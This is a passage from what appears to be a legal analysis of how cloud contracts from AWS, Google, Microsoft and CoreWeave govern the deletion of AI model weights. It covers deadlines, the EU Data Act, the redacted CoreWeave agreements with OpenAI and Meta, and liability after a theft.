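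In its main customer agreement, AWS (2026) makes promises about "Your Content," which covers checkpoints that a lab trains and saves in its own account. The DPA for AWS's sovereign cloud covers only personal data, and its general DPA appears to do the same. According to an older AWS guide, the general DPA applies when customers use AWS services to process personal data, and AWS's privacy page uses "customer data" as another name for the personal data that customers upload. The promises that apply to most weights are therefore those in the main agreement and its accompanying service terms.

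Google's and Microsoft's definitions, like AWS's, do not clearly cover weights that a lab supplies for a provider's own model catalogue.

### When Google's 180 days begin

Google promises to delete customer data as soon as reasonably practicable and within 180 days. The 180 days begin only once the customer has deleted the data and can no longer recover it. If the lab deletes the example file on 1 January 2027 with soft delete at its default of seven days, it can recover the file until 8 January, so Google's contractual deadline is 7 July, a week later than the date in its technical description. The deadline would be 28 September with the longest soft delete period, 90 days, or 30 June if the lab turned soft delete off beforehand.

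The 180-day period does not begin if the bucket keeps old versions and an engineer uses only the ordinary delete command. The lab can still recover the file, so Google has received no instruction to remove it. The engineer could wrongly believe for years that the period had begun.

Google treats the end of the contract as an instruction to delete everything that remains. It allows a recovery period of up to 30 days and then up to 180 more days, 210 in total. If the contract ended on 1 January, the deadline would be 30 July. The contract can also end later than the lab expects, because its term includes any period in which Google continues the service to help the lab move.

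A lab with more than one Google contract could wait much longer for deletion. If it uses the same checkpoints under two contracts, one ending in January 2027 and the other in January 2029, Google's automatic instruction to delete them takes effect only in 2029. The delay applies only to the automatic instruction, so the lab can avoid it by deleting the checkpoints itself.

The same deadlines apply to Google's bare-metal service, but Google's commitment to encrypt the data does not. The customer is responsible for encryption, access controls and backups, while Google remains responsible for the servers' physical security. If the lab didn't encrypt its drives, Google could hold readable weights for up to 180 days without breaking its deletion promise.

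In its addendum, Google also promises to erase each retired disk in several steps, have at least two independent validators check the erasure, and log the result under the disk's serial number. The promise covers "disks containing data," so a lab wouldn't have to show that its weights were personal data, as it might have to at AWS.

### Microsoft and AWS set fewer deadlines

Microsoft's contract gives customers who leave 90 days to retrieve their data and gives Microsoft another 90 days to delete it, which matches the schedule the company publishes. During the subscription, the contract guarantees only that customers can delete their data. It sets no deadline for Microsoft to remove the copies that remain after a customer does so.

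A lab therefore gets a firmer deletion promise when it ends its subscription than when it deletes a file and stays subscribed. If it deletes the example file on 1 January 2027 and its subscription runs until 1 January 2030, Microsoft's first contractual deadline for removing leftover copies is 30 June 2030. The copies would probably be gone years before then, but if any remained, the lab couldn't point to an earlier deadline that Microsoft had missed.

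This wording comes from the April 2025 edition of Microsoft's DPA. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that the only change Microsoft listed in its May 2026 revision was to how much notice it gives before using new AI subcontractors. Microsoft published another edition in November 2026, so a lab signing a contract now should check the deletion clause in that edition.

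Microsoft also accepts no liability for deleting data on this schedule. This protects Microsoft from a customer who wanted the data back, but doesn't excuse it for keeping data too long. Much of the standard wording deals with data loss, which worries most customers more than a provider keeping their data.

In its main agreement, AWS promises not to remove a customer's content for 30 days after the agreement ends, unless AWS ended it for a reason such as a serious breach. The customer can retrieve the content during those 30 days if it has paid its bills. The agreement's termination clauses set no date by which AWS must remove the content. AWS's only promise to delete the content is in its service terms, and that promise refers to technical documentation that gives no deadline.

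Even if a lab could show that its weights contained personal data, AWS's DPAs wouldn't give it a deadline for deletion. Under the sovereign cloud version, customers can request deletion through the service's controls for up to 90 days after the agreement ends. AWS agrees to delete the data but doesn't say when it will finish. An older version of the general DPA, quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, has a similar clause. Under that version, customers could lose the right to retrieve or delete their remaining data if exercising it might expose AWS to liability.

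Courts often interpret a duty with no deadline as a duty to act within a reasonable time, so the missing deadline doesn't allow AWS to keep the weights forever. But the lab would have to prove how long was reasonable for a storage system whose workings only AWS knows in detail.

The table gives the latest date by which each company must delete the example file under these terms.

| What happens on 1 January 2027 | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
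|---|---|---|---|
| The lab deletes the file and remains a customer | 7 July 2027, or 30 June with soft delete off | No date | No date |
| The contract or subscription ends while the file is still stored | 30 July 2027 | No date, and normally no removal before 31 January | 30 June 2027 |

Google's deadlines don't apply to data that the law requires it to keep. Where European data protection law applies, only a European legal requirement counts, but under other privacy laws any applicable law can count. Neither rule clearly covers weights that contain no personal data. However, Google promises to delete data only "in accordance with applicable law," so it would have a strong argument for obeying a court order to keep them. Microsoft's deadline doesn't apply to data that its DPA authorizes it to keep.

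### Protection while the weights await deletion

Google's addendum stays in force until Google has deleted all the customer's data, even if the main agreement has already ended. Until then, Google must keep the data secure, limit its staff's access to what is strictly necessary, and notify the customer of any breach. If someone stole a leftover copy on day 150 and Google found out, it would have to tell the lab.

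AWS's main agreement gives a departing lab less protection. Its list of sections that continue to apply after termination omits the one in which AWS promises to help secure customers' content and not to access or use it without a good reason. The list also omits AWS's promise, in the service terms, not to use a customer's content to compete with that customer, which would matter to a lab whose provider builds rival models.

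The omission may matter less than it seems. The list includes the clause under which AWS gains no rights to the customer's content. It also can't be complete, because it leaves out AWS's promise to delete content after an account closes, which would be pointless if it ended with the agreement. The service terms take priority over the main agreement where the two conflict, and a lab could probably also use trade secret law. Still, the lab would be better off with a clause stating that AWS's security and privacy promises last until the final copy is gone.

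AWS's duty to report breaches is also narrower than Google's. In the sovereign cloud DPA, AWS promises to report only breaches that affect personal data, and the main agreement makes no similar promise for other content. A lab therefore couldn't rely on the standard agreement to make AWS report stolen weights, though AWS might well do so anyway to protect its reputation and its business with the lab. The agreement's confidentiality clause requires customers to protect AWS's confidential information for five years after the agreement ends, but doesn't require AWS to protect theirs.

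### What a lab could recover after a theft

If AWS keeps a copy of the weights for longer than it should and someone steals it, the lab loses much of the value of its model and may lose customers to whoever runs the stolen copy. Under AWS's standard agreement, neither company is liable to the other for the value of the customer's content, or for lost profits, revenue, customers or opportunities. The lab could probably claim only direct costs, such as the cost of investigating the theft.

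The agreement also caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to it. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the 2-terabyte example file costs $40 a month, so a cap based on that file alone would be $480. The cap for the full set of 90 checkpoints would be about $302,000, while training a model like this could cost a lab hundreds of millions of dollars.

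The lab could argue that the relevant services included the computers it rented as well as the storage. For a customer the size of Anthropic, that could raise the cap to billions of dollars. But a higher cap wouldn't help much if the lab's main losses didn't count towards the claim.

The cap could also shrink after the lab leaves AWS. If the lab left on 1 January 2027 and a thief took a leftover copy in March 2028, the lab would have paid AWS nothing in the 12 months before the theft, so the cap would be zero if the liability arose on the day of the theft. The lab could argue that the liability arose earlier, when AWS should have deleted the copy, but it would have to prove when that was, and the contract sets no deadline.

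A similar problem affects services that AWS is still testing. AWS limits its liability for a test service to what the customer paid for that service over 12 months, so the cap for a free service is zero. AWS advises customers not to use test services for sensitive data. A lab trying new AI hardware or software before its general release should therefore use a model whose loss would do it little harm.

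Customers in the EU are better protected. If a customer's account is in an EU country and its contract is with AWS's Luxembourg company, the exclusions and the cap don't limit AWS's liability for gross negligence or willful misconduct. This could help a lab if AWS had known for months that a deletion system was broken and had done nothing. It might help less if an AWS employee stole the weights, because AWS could argue that the employee's misconduct wasn't its own. An American lab's contract has no such clause, so the lab would have to show that the law prevented AWS from limiting its liability.

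Google's addendum doesn't specify compensation for a missed deletion deadline, so what Google would owe depends on the main agreement. Google does accept full liability for its subcontractors' mistakes, which matters because some of its storage runs on servers owned by another company, NetApp.

If the lab learned about a leftover copy before anyone stole it, an order to delete the copy would help it more than compensation. Customers of AWS's main US company have to take most disputes to arbitration, but the arbitrator can order AWS to act. Either side can also ask a court to stop the misuse of its intellectual property. However, the lab has to know the copy exists, and the standard contracts give it limited rights to inspect the provider's systems.

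### Changes to the terms

AWS can change its customer agreement by posting a new version on its website. The new terms normally take effect immediately, and customers accept them by continuing to use the service. AWS makes customers responsible for checking the site. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, recorded versions dated 13 March and 18 May 2026, and AWS published another on 1 June. At least some of these changes were routine. For example, ConductAtlas recorded that in June AWS changed which of its companies contracts with customers in Mexico.

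Because the deletion promise refers to technical documentation, AWS might be able to change the promise by editing that documentation, without revising the agreement. A lab that had already left would have a good argument that later changes didn't apply to it, since it was no longer using the service. A lab should keep copies of the contract and the documentation from the day it closes its account.

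In a contract that Google (2023) signed with one customer, material changes to its online terms normally took effect 30 days after it gave notice, but changes to the DPA, which a separate clause covered, took effect immediately. Google's current DPA allows it to update its security measures only if this doesn't materially reduce the security of its services.

Microsoft offers more certainty because the DPA in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stays the same until the subscription ends, with exceptions for new features and government requirements. For a lab with a multi-year contract, this may matter more than a slightly shorter deletion deadline that the provider can change at any time.

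A lab that negotiates its own terms also has to check which document takes priority. Google's and Microsoft's addenda each override the rest of the contract where they conflict with it. Suppose a lab gets Google to agree to a 30-day deletion deadline, but the deadline appears only in the main agreement. If Google then took 100 days, it could argue that the addendum's 180-day limit applied. The lab could reply that the two clauses didn't conflict, because Google could have met both by deleting within 30 days. The lab could avoid this dispute by amending the addendum as well.

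### Why the GDPR rarely covers weights

The deletion clauses in these addenda are similar partly because the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires them for personal data. The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a lab stores personal data with a cloud company, the lab is usually the controller and the cloud company the processor.

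Article 28 of the GDPR sets out what the contract between a data controller and its processor must include. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions and keep the data secure and confidential. When the service ends, it must return or delete all the personal data, whichever the controller chooses, and delete existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. Article 28 doesn't set a deadline in days.

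Weights mostly record statistical patterns, unlike a customer database. But language models can memorize and repeat parts of their training text, including people's names and contact details. A lab could therefore argue that its weights contain personal data. Whether this makes the weights themselves personal data is disputed, and the answer may differ between models.

A lab would have good reasons not to make this argument. If its weights were personal data, people whose details the model had memorized might be able to demand that the lab correct or erase those details, which is difficult to do in a trained model. The lab would also need a legal basis for every copy it kept. In return, it would gain a deletion right that has no deadline and applies only when the service ends, which is less than Google already promises in its contract.

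The larger difference is who can enforce the rules. European regulators imposed €1.15 billion in GDPR fines in 2025, according to PPC Land, so a cloud company that mishandles personal data risks a fine as well as a claim from the customer. If it keeps weights for too long and they contain no personal data, regulators have no grounds to act under the GDPR, and the lab has to enforce the contract itself.

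Article 28 applies to other data a lab stores, such as users' conversations and training text that contains personal information. A lab that deletes conversations and weights from the same bucket could therefore have different legal rights over each.

### The EU Data Act's rule on full erasure

The EU Data Act fits model weights better because its rules on cloud services aren't limited to personal data. The rules are meant to make it easier for customers to change providers. *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says they also apply to providers outside the EU. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, says they cover contracts with EU customers.

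Article 25, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires these contracts to guarantee "full erasure" of the customer's exportable data and digital assets. Up to three stages come before erasure. The provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has up to 30 days to help the customer move, after which the customer must have at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

If the lab gave two months' notice on 1 January 2027, the notice period would end on 1 March, the move on 31 March and the retrieval period on 30 April. The provider would then have to erase the weights. According to *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider could extend the move to seven months if it could show that 30 days was technically unfeasible. The retrieval period would then last until 31 October.

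The size of the weights wouldn't justify such an extension, because the lab could copy even the full set of checkpoints in under two weeks. Moving a whole training system to another company's chips could take much longer, so the lab and the cloud provider might disagree about whether the weights and the system had to move together.

The Act's erasure rule has several gaps. It applies after a successful switch, as Loyens & Loeff explains, so a move that fails halfway may leave the lab without the guarantee. The customer and the provider can also agree on a later date. And the Act specifies when the duty to erase begins but not when the provider must finish, so a provider could argue that its usual backup schedule still applies. For Google, that could mean another 180 days after 30 April, until 27 October. The lab could reply that erasure isn't "full" while a backup survives, and the wording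 alone doesn't settle which of them is right.

Mondaq's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 3* also lists erasure as a way for the contract to end, so a customer may be able to leave by having its data erased instead of moving it. But the rule doesn't help a lab that deletes one old model and remains a customer, which is probably the most common case.

### Whether the Data Act covers weights and AI clusters

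The Act almost certainly covers a lab's own weights. Faegre Drinker's *The EU Data Act* describes exportable data as data that the customer's use of the service generates, which would include a model trained on the provider's machines. Taylor Wessing describes data and digital assets together as essentially the content or intellectual property that a customer uploads, which would include a finished model. The erasure clause covers data and assets that the customer directly generated or that directly relate to the customer, and a lab's weights fit either description.

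The main exclusion from exportable data is the protected intellectual property and trade secrets of the provider or a third party. If a bank fine-tunes a lab's private model on a cloud service, the original weights belong to the lab, so the bank's right to erasure may cover only its own changes. The lab may have no right to have the original weights erased either, because it isn't the customer whose contract is ending.

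Some AI clusters may not count as cloud services under the Act. The definition requires a shared pool of computing resources that customers can obtain and release quickly, with little involvement from the provider. S3 and Azure storage easily meet this definition, but a data center might not if one lab rents all of it under a contract that took months to negotiate.

The Act also exempts a service from some of its switching rules if the provider built most of the service's main features for a single customer and doesn't sell it widely. DLA Piper describes this as an exception to the right to switch. But the Act lists the specific rules that don't apply, including those on switching charges, and Article 25 isn't on the list. A lab could therefore argue that even a contract for a custom-built service must guarantee full erasure. Test versions offered for a limited time are exempt from all the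 switching rules.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for some custom-made services, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal covered contracts signed by 12 September 2025 and excluded rentals of basic computing infrastructure. It would therefore do little to weaken the rights of a lab that rents servers and storage, but it could affect older contracts for AI services built on that infrastructure.

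The providers have added the Act's requirements to their contracts in separate documents. AWS's service terms include an EU Data Act addendum for customers whose use the Act covers. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* applies to orders placed from 12 September 2025 by customers in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighboring countries), and it overrides CoreWeave's main agreement where the two differ. An American lab that orders through its US company gets no rights from CoreWeave's addendum, so it has to negotiate any guarantee of full erasure itself.

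## What OpenAI and Meta negotiated with CoreWeave

Labs and cloud providers normally keep their negotiated contracts secret, but CoreWeave has published redacted versions of one contract with OpenAI and one with Meta. OpenAI in particular won protections that the large providers' standard terms don't offer. The published versions omit the details that matter most for deletion.

### How the contracts became public

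US securities rules generally require a listed company to publish any contract its business substantially depends on. CoreWeave relies on a few very large customers, so the rules can cover its contracts with them. A company may redact details that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers bare-metal servers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on 7 May 2025, and CoreWeave's chief executive signed it the next day. CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file the terms publicly, but OpenAI couldn't refuse unreasonably.

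CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta took effect on 10 December 2023. CoreWeave appears to have filed it in September 2025, around the time it announced a deal with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand*, 2025). Meta was still using the agreement on 31 March 2026, when it placed another order under it, according to a CoreWeave filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

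CoreWeave marks each redaction with an asterisk in brackets, whether it removed one number or a whole paragraph. The missing details include the liability caps, the deadlines for reporting a breach, and the time CoreWeave has to delete Meta's data after the contract ends. In OpenAI's agreement, repeated gaps after "this Agreement" suggest that the companies have a second, related contract whose name CoreWeave removed.

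The published versions also list the exhibits, six for OpenAI and eight for Meta, only by title. Four of Meta's are versions of documents posted online: Meta's data protection addendum and CoreWeave's policies on acceptable use, privacy and maintenance. But neither published version includes the security standards, which are the most likely place for rules on how CoreWeave wipes a drive.

### What "zero retention" means for OpenAI

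OpenAI's agreement protects "Processed Customer Data," which covers any files that someone uploads, creates, changes or stores in the computing environment OpenAI runs on CoreWeave's servers. A checkpoint saved during training clearly qualifies, so OpenAI avoids the dispute over definitions that a lab could have with AWS.

Under section 4(a), CoreWeave may not access, intercept, use, share or disclose this data, except where the law or a demand such as a subpoena requires it. Even then, it must notify OpenAI in writing first and help it seek a court order to keep the data confidential. CoreWeave may store and move the data to provide the service. Section 4(a) has no exception for technical support, so a technician who repairs a server has no general permission to look through its drives.

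Section 4(f), on deletion, is a single sentence in which CoreWeave promises to "implement a zero retention policy" in line with its security standards and subject to applicable law. The main agreement doesn't define zero retention. The term could mean that CoreWeave never makes its own copies, so nothing remains once OpenAI deletes a file, or that CoreWeave must delete everything as soon as OpenAI returns a server. Under either reading, it is unclear whether the old data must be physically erased or only made unreadable.

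CoreWeave can realistically promise zero retention on its local drives because of how it encrypts them. That promise would be harder to keep for shared network storage, if OpenAI's orders include any.

The details are probably in Exhibit E, the missing security standards. If the documents conflict, the exhibits override the main agreement, and OpenAI's individual orders override both. For example, if Exhibit E gave CoreWeave 30 days to remove leftover data, CoreWeave could argue that the 30 days applied despite the word "zero." The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI has a stricter deadline than Google's standard 180 days.

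The word "policy" could also cause a dispute. If CoreWeave had a sound policy but a technician missed one drive, it could argue that it had still implemented the policy. OpenAI could reply that implementing a policy means applying it to every drive.

### When OpenAI's contract ends

CoreWeave and OpenAI's agreement lists the deletion promise in section 4(f) among the terms that survive after the agreement ends, along with the limits on access, the confidentiality rules and the ban on copying OpenAI's data for third parties. By contrast, AWS's standard agreement doesn't list its promises about security and access among the terms that survive.

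OpenAI's list of surviving terms omits CoreWeave's general security duties and its detailed duty to report security incidents, but any unlisted term that should survive "by its nature" also does. The confidentiality rules, which are on the list, require CoreWeave to tell OpenAI promptly if it learns of an unauthorized disclosure. If someone stole a leftover checkpoint a year after OpenAI left, CoreWeave would still have to report the theft once it found out.

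OpenAI also gets time to move its weights and wipe the drives itself. Whichever company ends the agreement, CoreWeave normally has to keep the servers running for a transition period, whose minimum and maximum lengths are redacted. It must give OpenAI at least two weeks' written notice of the period's end date. If CoreWeave ends the agreement because OpenAI hasn't paid, it has to continue the service only if a condition, which is redacted, is met.

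If CoreWeave ends the agreement because OpenAI has seriously breached it or become insolvent, Section 10(d) allows CoreWeave to sell the servers, transfer them or set them up for a new customer. Before it sells or transfers any of them, it must remove OpenAI's technology, configurations and confidential information.

Read literally, this promise doesn't require CoreWeave to remove anything before it sets up a server for a new customer. Cloud companies probably rent servers to new customers more often than they sell them. OpenAI could argue that "transferring" includes renting, and the zero retention promise should cover the server anyway. The clause also doesn't specify a method of removal, and it doesn't apply when the contract expires or when a broken server leaves OpenAI's cluster.

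CoreWeave and OpenAI would also both want new customers on the servers quickly, because CoreWeave has to use its best efforts to resell the capacity and deducts the proceeds from what OpenAI owes. This adds to the usual pressure to rush wiping the servers.

### Testing, logging and stricter security

OpenAI has the right to test CoreWeave's security, including by trying to break into its systems. It could use this right to check how well CoreWeave erases servers, for example by repeating Eclypsium's experiment at IBM with marked drives instead of altered firmware. OpenAI must take reasonable care not to cause a security incident, and any interruption its tests cause doesn't count against CoreWeave's promised uptime.

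OpenAI must promptly give CoreWeave the results of any tests, which are normally CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI found that CoreWeave had failed to wipe its drives, it probably couldn't warn CoreWeave's other customers. The right to test also isn't on the list of terms that survive the end of the contract, so OpenAI may lose it just when it has returned its last servers.

Section 4(i) allows CoreWeave to collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, capacity use and security events. These statistics must not contain OpenAI's data or allow anyone to discover it. This reduces the risk that traces of OpenAI's work will remain in CoreWeave's logs after the files are deleted. It might also leave investigators with fewer records after a leak, although CoreWeave can still monitor security events and must preserve records related to a breach.

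Meta accepted broader monitoring. CoreWeave may log how Meta uses the service and use the statistics for any internal business purpose, as long as they don't include Meta's stored data or identify Meta. The logs might show when a training job started and how many chips it used, but they wouldn't contain weights.

OpenAI can also request stricter security later. For instance, it could ask CoreWeave to shred every drive that had held weights, and CoreWeave would have to agree unless this was technically or commercially impracticable. OpenAI would pay the cost plus a profit margin, and the companies would have to sign a separate order. CoreWeave can decline Meta's requests for new features.

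### What Meta has to request

While Meta remains a customer, CoreWeave promises only to let Meta delete data in ways the service supports. Section 4(g) sets no deadline for removing any copies left behind, and neither does Microsoft's standard contract.

When the agreement expires or Meta closes an account, Meta can ask CoreWeave to delete all of Meta's data, including existing copies. CoreWeave may first keep the data for a recovery period, whose length is redacted. It must then delete the data "as soon as reasonably practicable," and the text right after that phrase is also redacted.

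The clause closely resembles Google's standard deletion clause, so the second redaction probably hides a maximum number of days. If the agreement expired on 1 January 2027 and both numbers matched Google's, CoreWeave would have 30 days for recovery and 180 more for deletion, so its deadline would be 30 July. If Meta had negotiated the 180 days down to 30, the deadline would be 2 March.

Unlike Google's standard customers, Meta has to request this deletion under section 4(g). If Meta forgets, section 5(a)(g) may still protect it, because CoreWeave promises there to "securely delete" Meta's data once the services have ended and it no longer needs the data to provide them. That promise doesn't mention a request, but for stored files it applies "in accordance with" section 4(g), so CoreWeave could argue that it had no duty to delete until Meta asked. It would be safest for Meta to send the request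 on the day the agreement expires.

That day could be years after Meta stops using a cluster, because the agreement continues until every order under it has expired. Suppose one order ends in January 2027 and another in January 2030. Unless Meta deletes the first cluster's checkpoints itself or closes the account that holds them, it has no right to request their deletion until 2030. Each new order, like the one in March 2026, can postpone that right further.

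The clause in Meta's agreement with CoreWeave that should list the surviving terms reads only "Sections shall survive." The section numbers are missing, apparently by mistake, since there is no redaction mark in the gap. The deletion clause almost certainly survives, because much of it applies only after the agreement has expired. But Meta would have a weaker case than OpenAI for claiming that CoreWeave's other security duties continue while leftover copies await deletion.

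Meta's agreement also lacks a promise to clear servers before reselling them. If Meta breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the problem in time, CoreWeave can sell the reserved servers or set them up for a new customer. Meta would have to rely on its general deletion and confidentiality clauses.

In other respects, Meta's published terms are clearer than OpenAI's. They require CoreWeave to encrypt stored data, while any such requirement for OpenAI must be in a missing document. Meta's main agreement also takes priority over its exhibits, so the missing security standards can't override the deletion clause, although an individual order still can. If one of Meta's direct competitors buys CoreWeave, Meta can end the agreement after a redacted notice period, which could help keep leftover weights away from that competitor.

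### If a checkpoint leaked from an unwiped server

Suppose CoreWeave gives a server to a new customer without wiping it, and the new customer copies the 2-terabyte example file from the server's drives. This could happen only if the drives' encryption also failed. Assume that the lab loses $1 billion in revenue to people running the stolen model and spends $20 million on its investigation and response, and that both contracts cap CoreWeave's liability for security failures at $200 million. The real caps are redacted and may differ.

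OpenAI would want a court to treat the leak as a breach of confidentiality. CoreWeave has to protect OpenAI's confidential information at least as carefully as its own most important secrets, and keep unauthorized third parties from accessing it. OpenAI's contract doesn't cap liability for a breach of this duty, and OpenAI can claim lost revenue. If OpenAI could prove all its losses, it could recover $1.02 billion.

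CoreWeave would probably argue that it had breached only its security standards. A separate cap applies to such breaches, and OpenAI couldn't claim lost revenue for them. OpenAI might then recover only the $20 million, far less than the cap.

The two rules appear in the same sentence, and the leak seems to fit both. CoreWeave could argue that the cap on security breaches would mean little if every data leak also counted as an uncapped breach of confidentiality. OpenAI could reply that the cap would still apply to failures that expose no data, such as an attack that destroys data or shuts down the servers. It could also point out that the exception for confidentiality comes at the start of the sentence, before either cap.

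OpenAI's best argument may come from the next clause, which treats losses from an unauthorized disclosure of stored data as direct damages if a breach of the confidentiality section caused the disclosure. The clause would make little sense if a leak of stored data could never breach that section. So OpenAI probably has the better case, unless the missing exhibits or the redacted text change the result.

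Meta would have a harder time recovering more than the cap. Its agreement explicitly includes stored data in the definition of confidential information, and liability for breaches of confidentiality is again uncapped. But CoreWeave and Meta also agree that a breach of the privacy or security sections "shall not constitute a breach" of the confidentiality section. The duty to delete data securely is in the security section, so the cap would apply if CoreWeave failed to wipe the server.

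Meta's agreement also excludes lost profits and lost revenue. For breaches of confidentiality, the published text removes the cap but not this exclusion. A redacted sentence in the same clause might remove the exclusion in some cases. If it did so for security breaches, Meta could claim lost revenue, but the assumed cap would limit the total to $200 million.

| Customer | How a court classifies the leak | Can the customer claim lost revenue? | Assumed cap | Amount recovered |
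|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breach of confidentiality | Yes | None | $1.02 billion |
| OpenAI | Breach of security standards only | No | $200 million | $20 million |
| Meta | Breach of the privacy or security section | No, based on the published text | $200 million | $20 million |

CoreWeave could try another defense against Meta, which agreed that CoreWeave "will not in any way be liable" for Meta's stored data. This clause probably concerns what the data contains, such as illegal material. If it covered privacy and security breaches too, the contract would have little reason to cap CoreWeave's liability for them. OpenAI's version of the clause avoids the argument by referring to liability for the "content" of the data.

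CoreWeave's degree of fault would matter too. If CoreWeave committed gross negligence or willful misconduct, OpenAI's agreement removes the liability cap and the exclusion of lost revenue, as AWS's does for some EU customers. Meta's published terms have no such exception. But New York law governs both agreements, and New York courts generally don't enforce liability limits in cases of gross negligence, so Meta might be able to recover more than the cap.

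Third parties might also sue, for example if the stolen model revealed personal information from its training data. If CoreWeave's failures cause a security incident, CoreWeave must defend OpenAI against third-party claims over it and pay any resulting damages. Its similar promise to Meta covers only claims that CoreWeave's service violated someone's intellectual property or contractual rights.

OpenAI and Meta should at least learn about a missing drive, because their agreements count the loss of confidential information as a security incident. CoreWeave may have to report the loss before anyone knows whether a thief has read the drive.

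Meta may have had less reason to negotiate over stolen weights. When it signed in December 2023, it was giving away the weights of its Llama models, so a leak of a model it had already released would have done it little harm. Its missing exhibits include supplemental privacy requirements, which suggests it was more concerned about its users' personal data.

### What other filings add

These two contracts show that a very large customer can get promises from CoreWeave that the standard terms of AWS, Google and Microsoft don't include. They are weak evidence of what a smaller lab could get, or of whether those three companies would agree to similar terms. Why OpenAI got more than Meta is also unclear. OpenAI may have had more bargaining power or cared more about its weights, but it also signed later and rented a different kind of service.

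BamSEC's list of CoreWeave's filings, *CoreWeave Inc*, includes other redacted service agreements whose titles don't name the customer. Some may be copies of the agreements with OpenAI and Meta.

Other companies' filings and announcements reveal less about deletion. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc* lists several redacted contracts from the AI chip company's 2026 stock-market filing, but most of their titles don't name the other party. One exception is an agreement to supply goods to the technology group G42, which may have little to do with rented servers. IREN, a data center company, has announced a $9.7 billion contract to provide cloud services to Microsoft. Microsoft might need a deletion promise from IREN before it could reliably promise its own customers that their data on those servers would be deleted.

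Anthropic's filing would be the most useful, because the company rents from so many providers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to list its shares, came with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026) sorted them into groups in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The exhibits include financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, two office leases and a lease for chips, but Rijo doesn't describe any of them as a cloud services agreement.

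SpaceX's stock-market filing gives the price of its original deal with Anthropic and the 90 days' notice either company must give to end it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). These terms don't show what happens to Anthropic's weights if either company ends the deal.

Anthropic's amended prospectus shows how hard it would be to leave Amazon over a missed deletion. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel its spending commitment only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. If Amazon missed a copy of some weights but deleted it when Anthropic complained, it would probably have fixed the breach. Amazon would find this harder to argue if someone had stolen the weights, because deleting its own copy wouldn't retrieve the stolen one.

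Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until April 2036. In its standard terms, Microsoft promises to remove leftover copies only when the contract ends. If Amazon had made Anthropic the same promise, and Anthropic deleted a model in January 2027, Amazon might not be contractually required to remove the leftover copies until more than nine years later. Anthropic may have negotiated an earlier deadline, but the terms are not public.

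## What a lab can see and prove after it deletes

A lab that negotiates a strict deletion deadline can enforce it only if it finds out when the provider misses it. The lab's own records show little more than its deletion request. To learn what happened next, the lab has to rely on the provider or on auditors the provider hired.

### The lab's own records

Suppose the lab deletes its 2-terabyte example file from a storage service on 1 January 2027 and schedules its customer-managed key for destruction. The lab can collect four kinds of evidence.

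| What the lab sees | What this establishes | What could still exist |
|---|---|---|
| A success response | The provider accepted the command | The whole file, if the command only hid it |
| No file in the normal listing | Ordinary requests no longer reach the file | Old versions, soft-deleted copies, replicas, backups |
| An entry in the lab's audit log, if logging was on | Who gave the command, and when | The same copies |
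| A record that the key is destroyed | The lab can no longer use the key | Backups of the key, and copies of the weights that the key never protected |

None of this evidence changes as the provider carries out the deletion. Under Google's default soft-delete setting, the lab can no longer restore the file after 8 January. It sees the same thing on 9 January, when every replica may be intact, and on 30 June, when the last backup should have expired, and it would still see the same thing in 2030 if one backup had never expired.

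The lab can't inspect the replicas, the freed space or the provider's internal backups. If a provider employee copied the file while investigating a fault, the lab would find out only if the provider logged the access and shared the log.

The records are still worth keeping because Google's 180 days begin only when the lab can no longer recover the file, and the lab would need its logs to prove that date. Before deleting anything, the lab should also save a list of existing versions, snapshots and keys. It should store all these records outside the account, since it may lose access to them when it closes the account.

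### Logs of what the provider's staff do

Google offers customers a second set of logs, called Access Transparency, which covers its own staff. According to Google's *Overview of Access Transparency*, each entry records the resource, action, time and reason, along with the employee's location, job category and employer. To find out exactly who opened its file, a lab would have to ask Google. Customers can set up alerts on these logs, and a related product, Access Approval, lets them approve requests from Google's staff before the staff can see anything.

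The logs are off by default, according to Cloudaware, a company that sells cloud management software, so a lab has to turn them on in advance. They also have gaps, and Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists most of them. Google makes no entry if the law forbids it to tell the customer, or if the customer's own permission settings gave the employee access, although the ordinary audit logs cover the second case if they are on. Google also leaves out queries that don't target one customer's data, such as a search for the average size of records in a database that many customers share.

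The most important logging exemption here covers Google's standard automated systems. These systems make the replicas, take the snapshots and carry out the deletion, so the logs record none of this work. An insider acting alone would find it hard to exploit the exemption, because Google requires several people to review the code before it runs. According to a 2025 copy of Google's *Supported services*, Google also didn't log some other kinds of staff access for Vertex AI, its hosted AI service.

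Google's descriptions of its Access Transparency logs don't mention data that a customer has already deleted. The logs are supposed to cover access to content that the customer "uploaded into an Access Transparency supported service." A deleted file fits that description, and deleted data isn't on the list of exclusions. But an entry has to name the affected resource, which may no longer exist, and Google might not treat an internal backup system as a supported service. It's also unclear where the entry would go if the lab had closed its account. A lab that cares about this should get a written answer from Google before it leaves.

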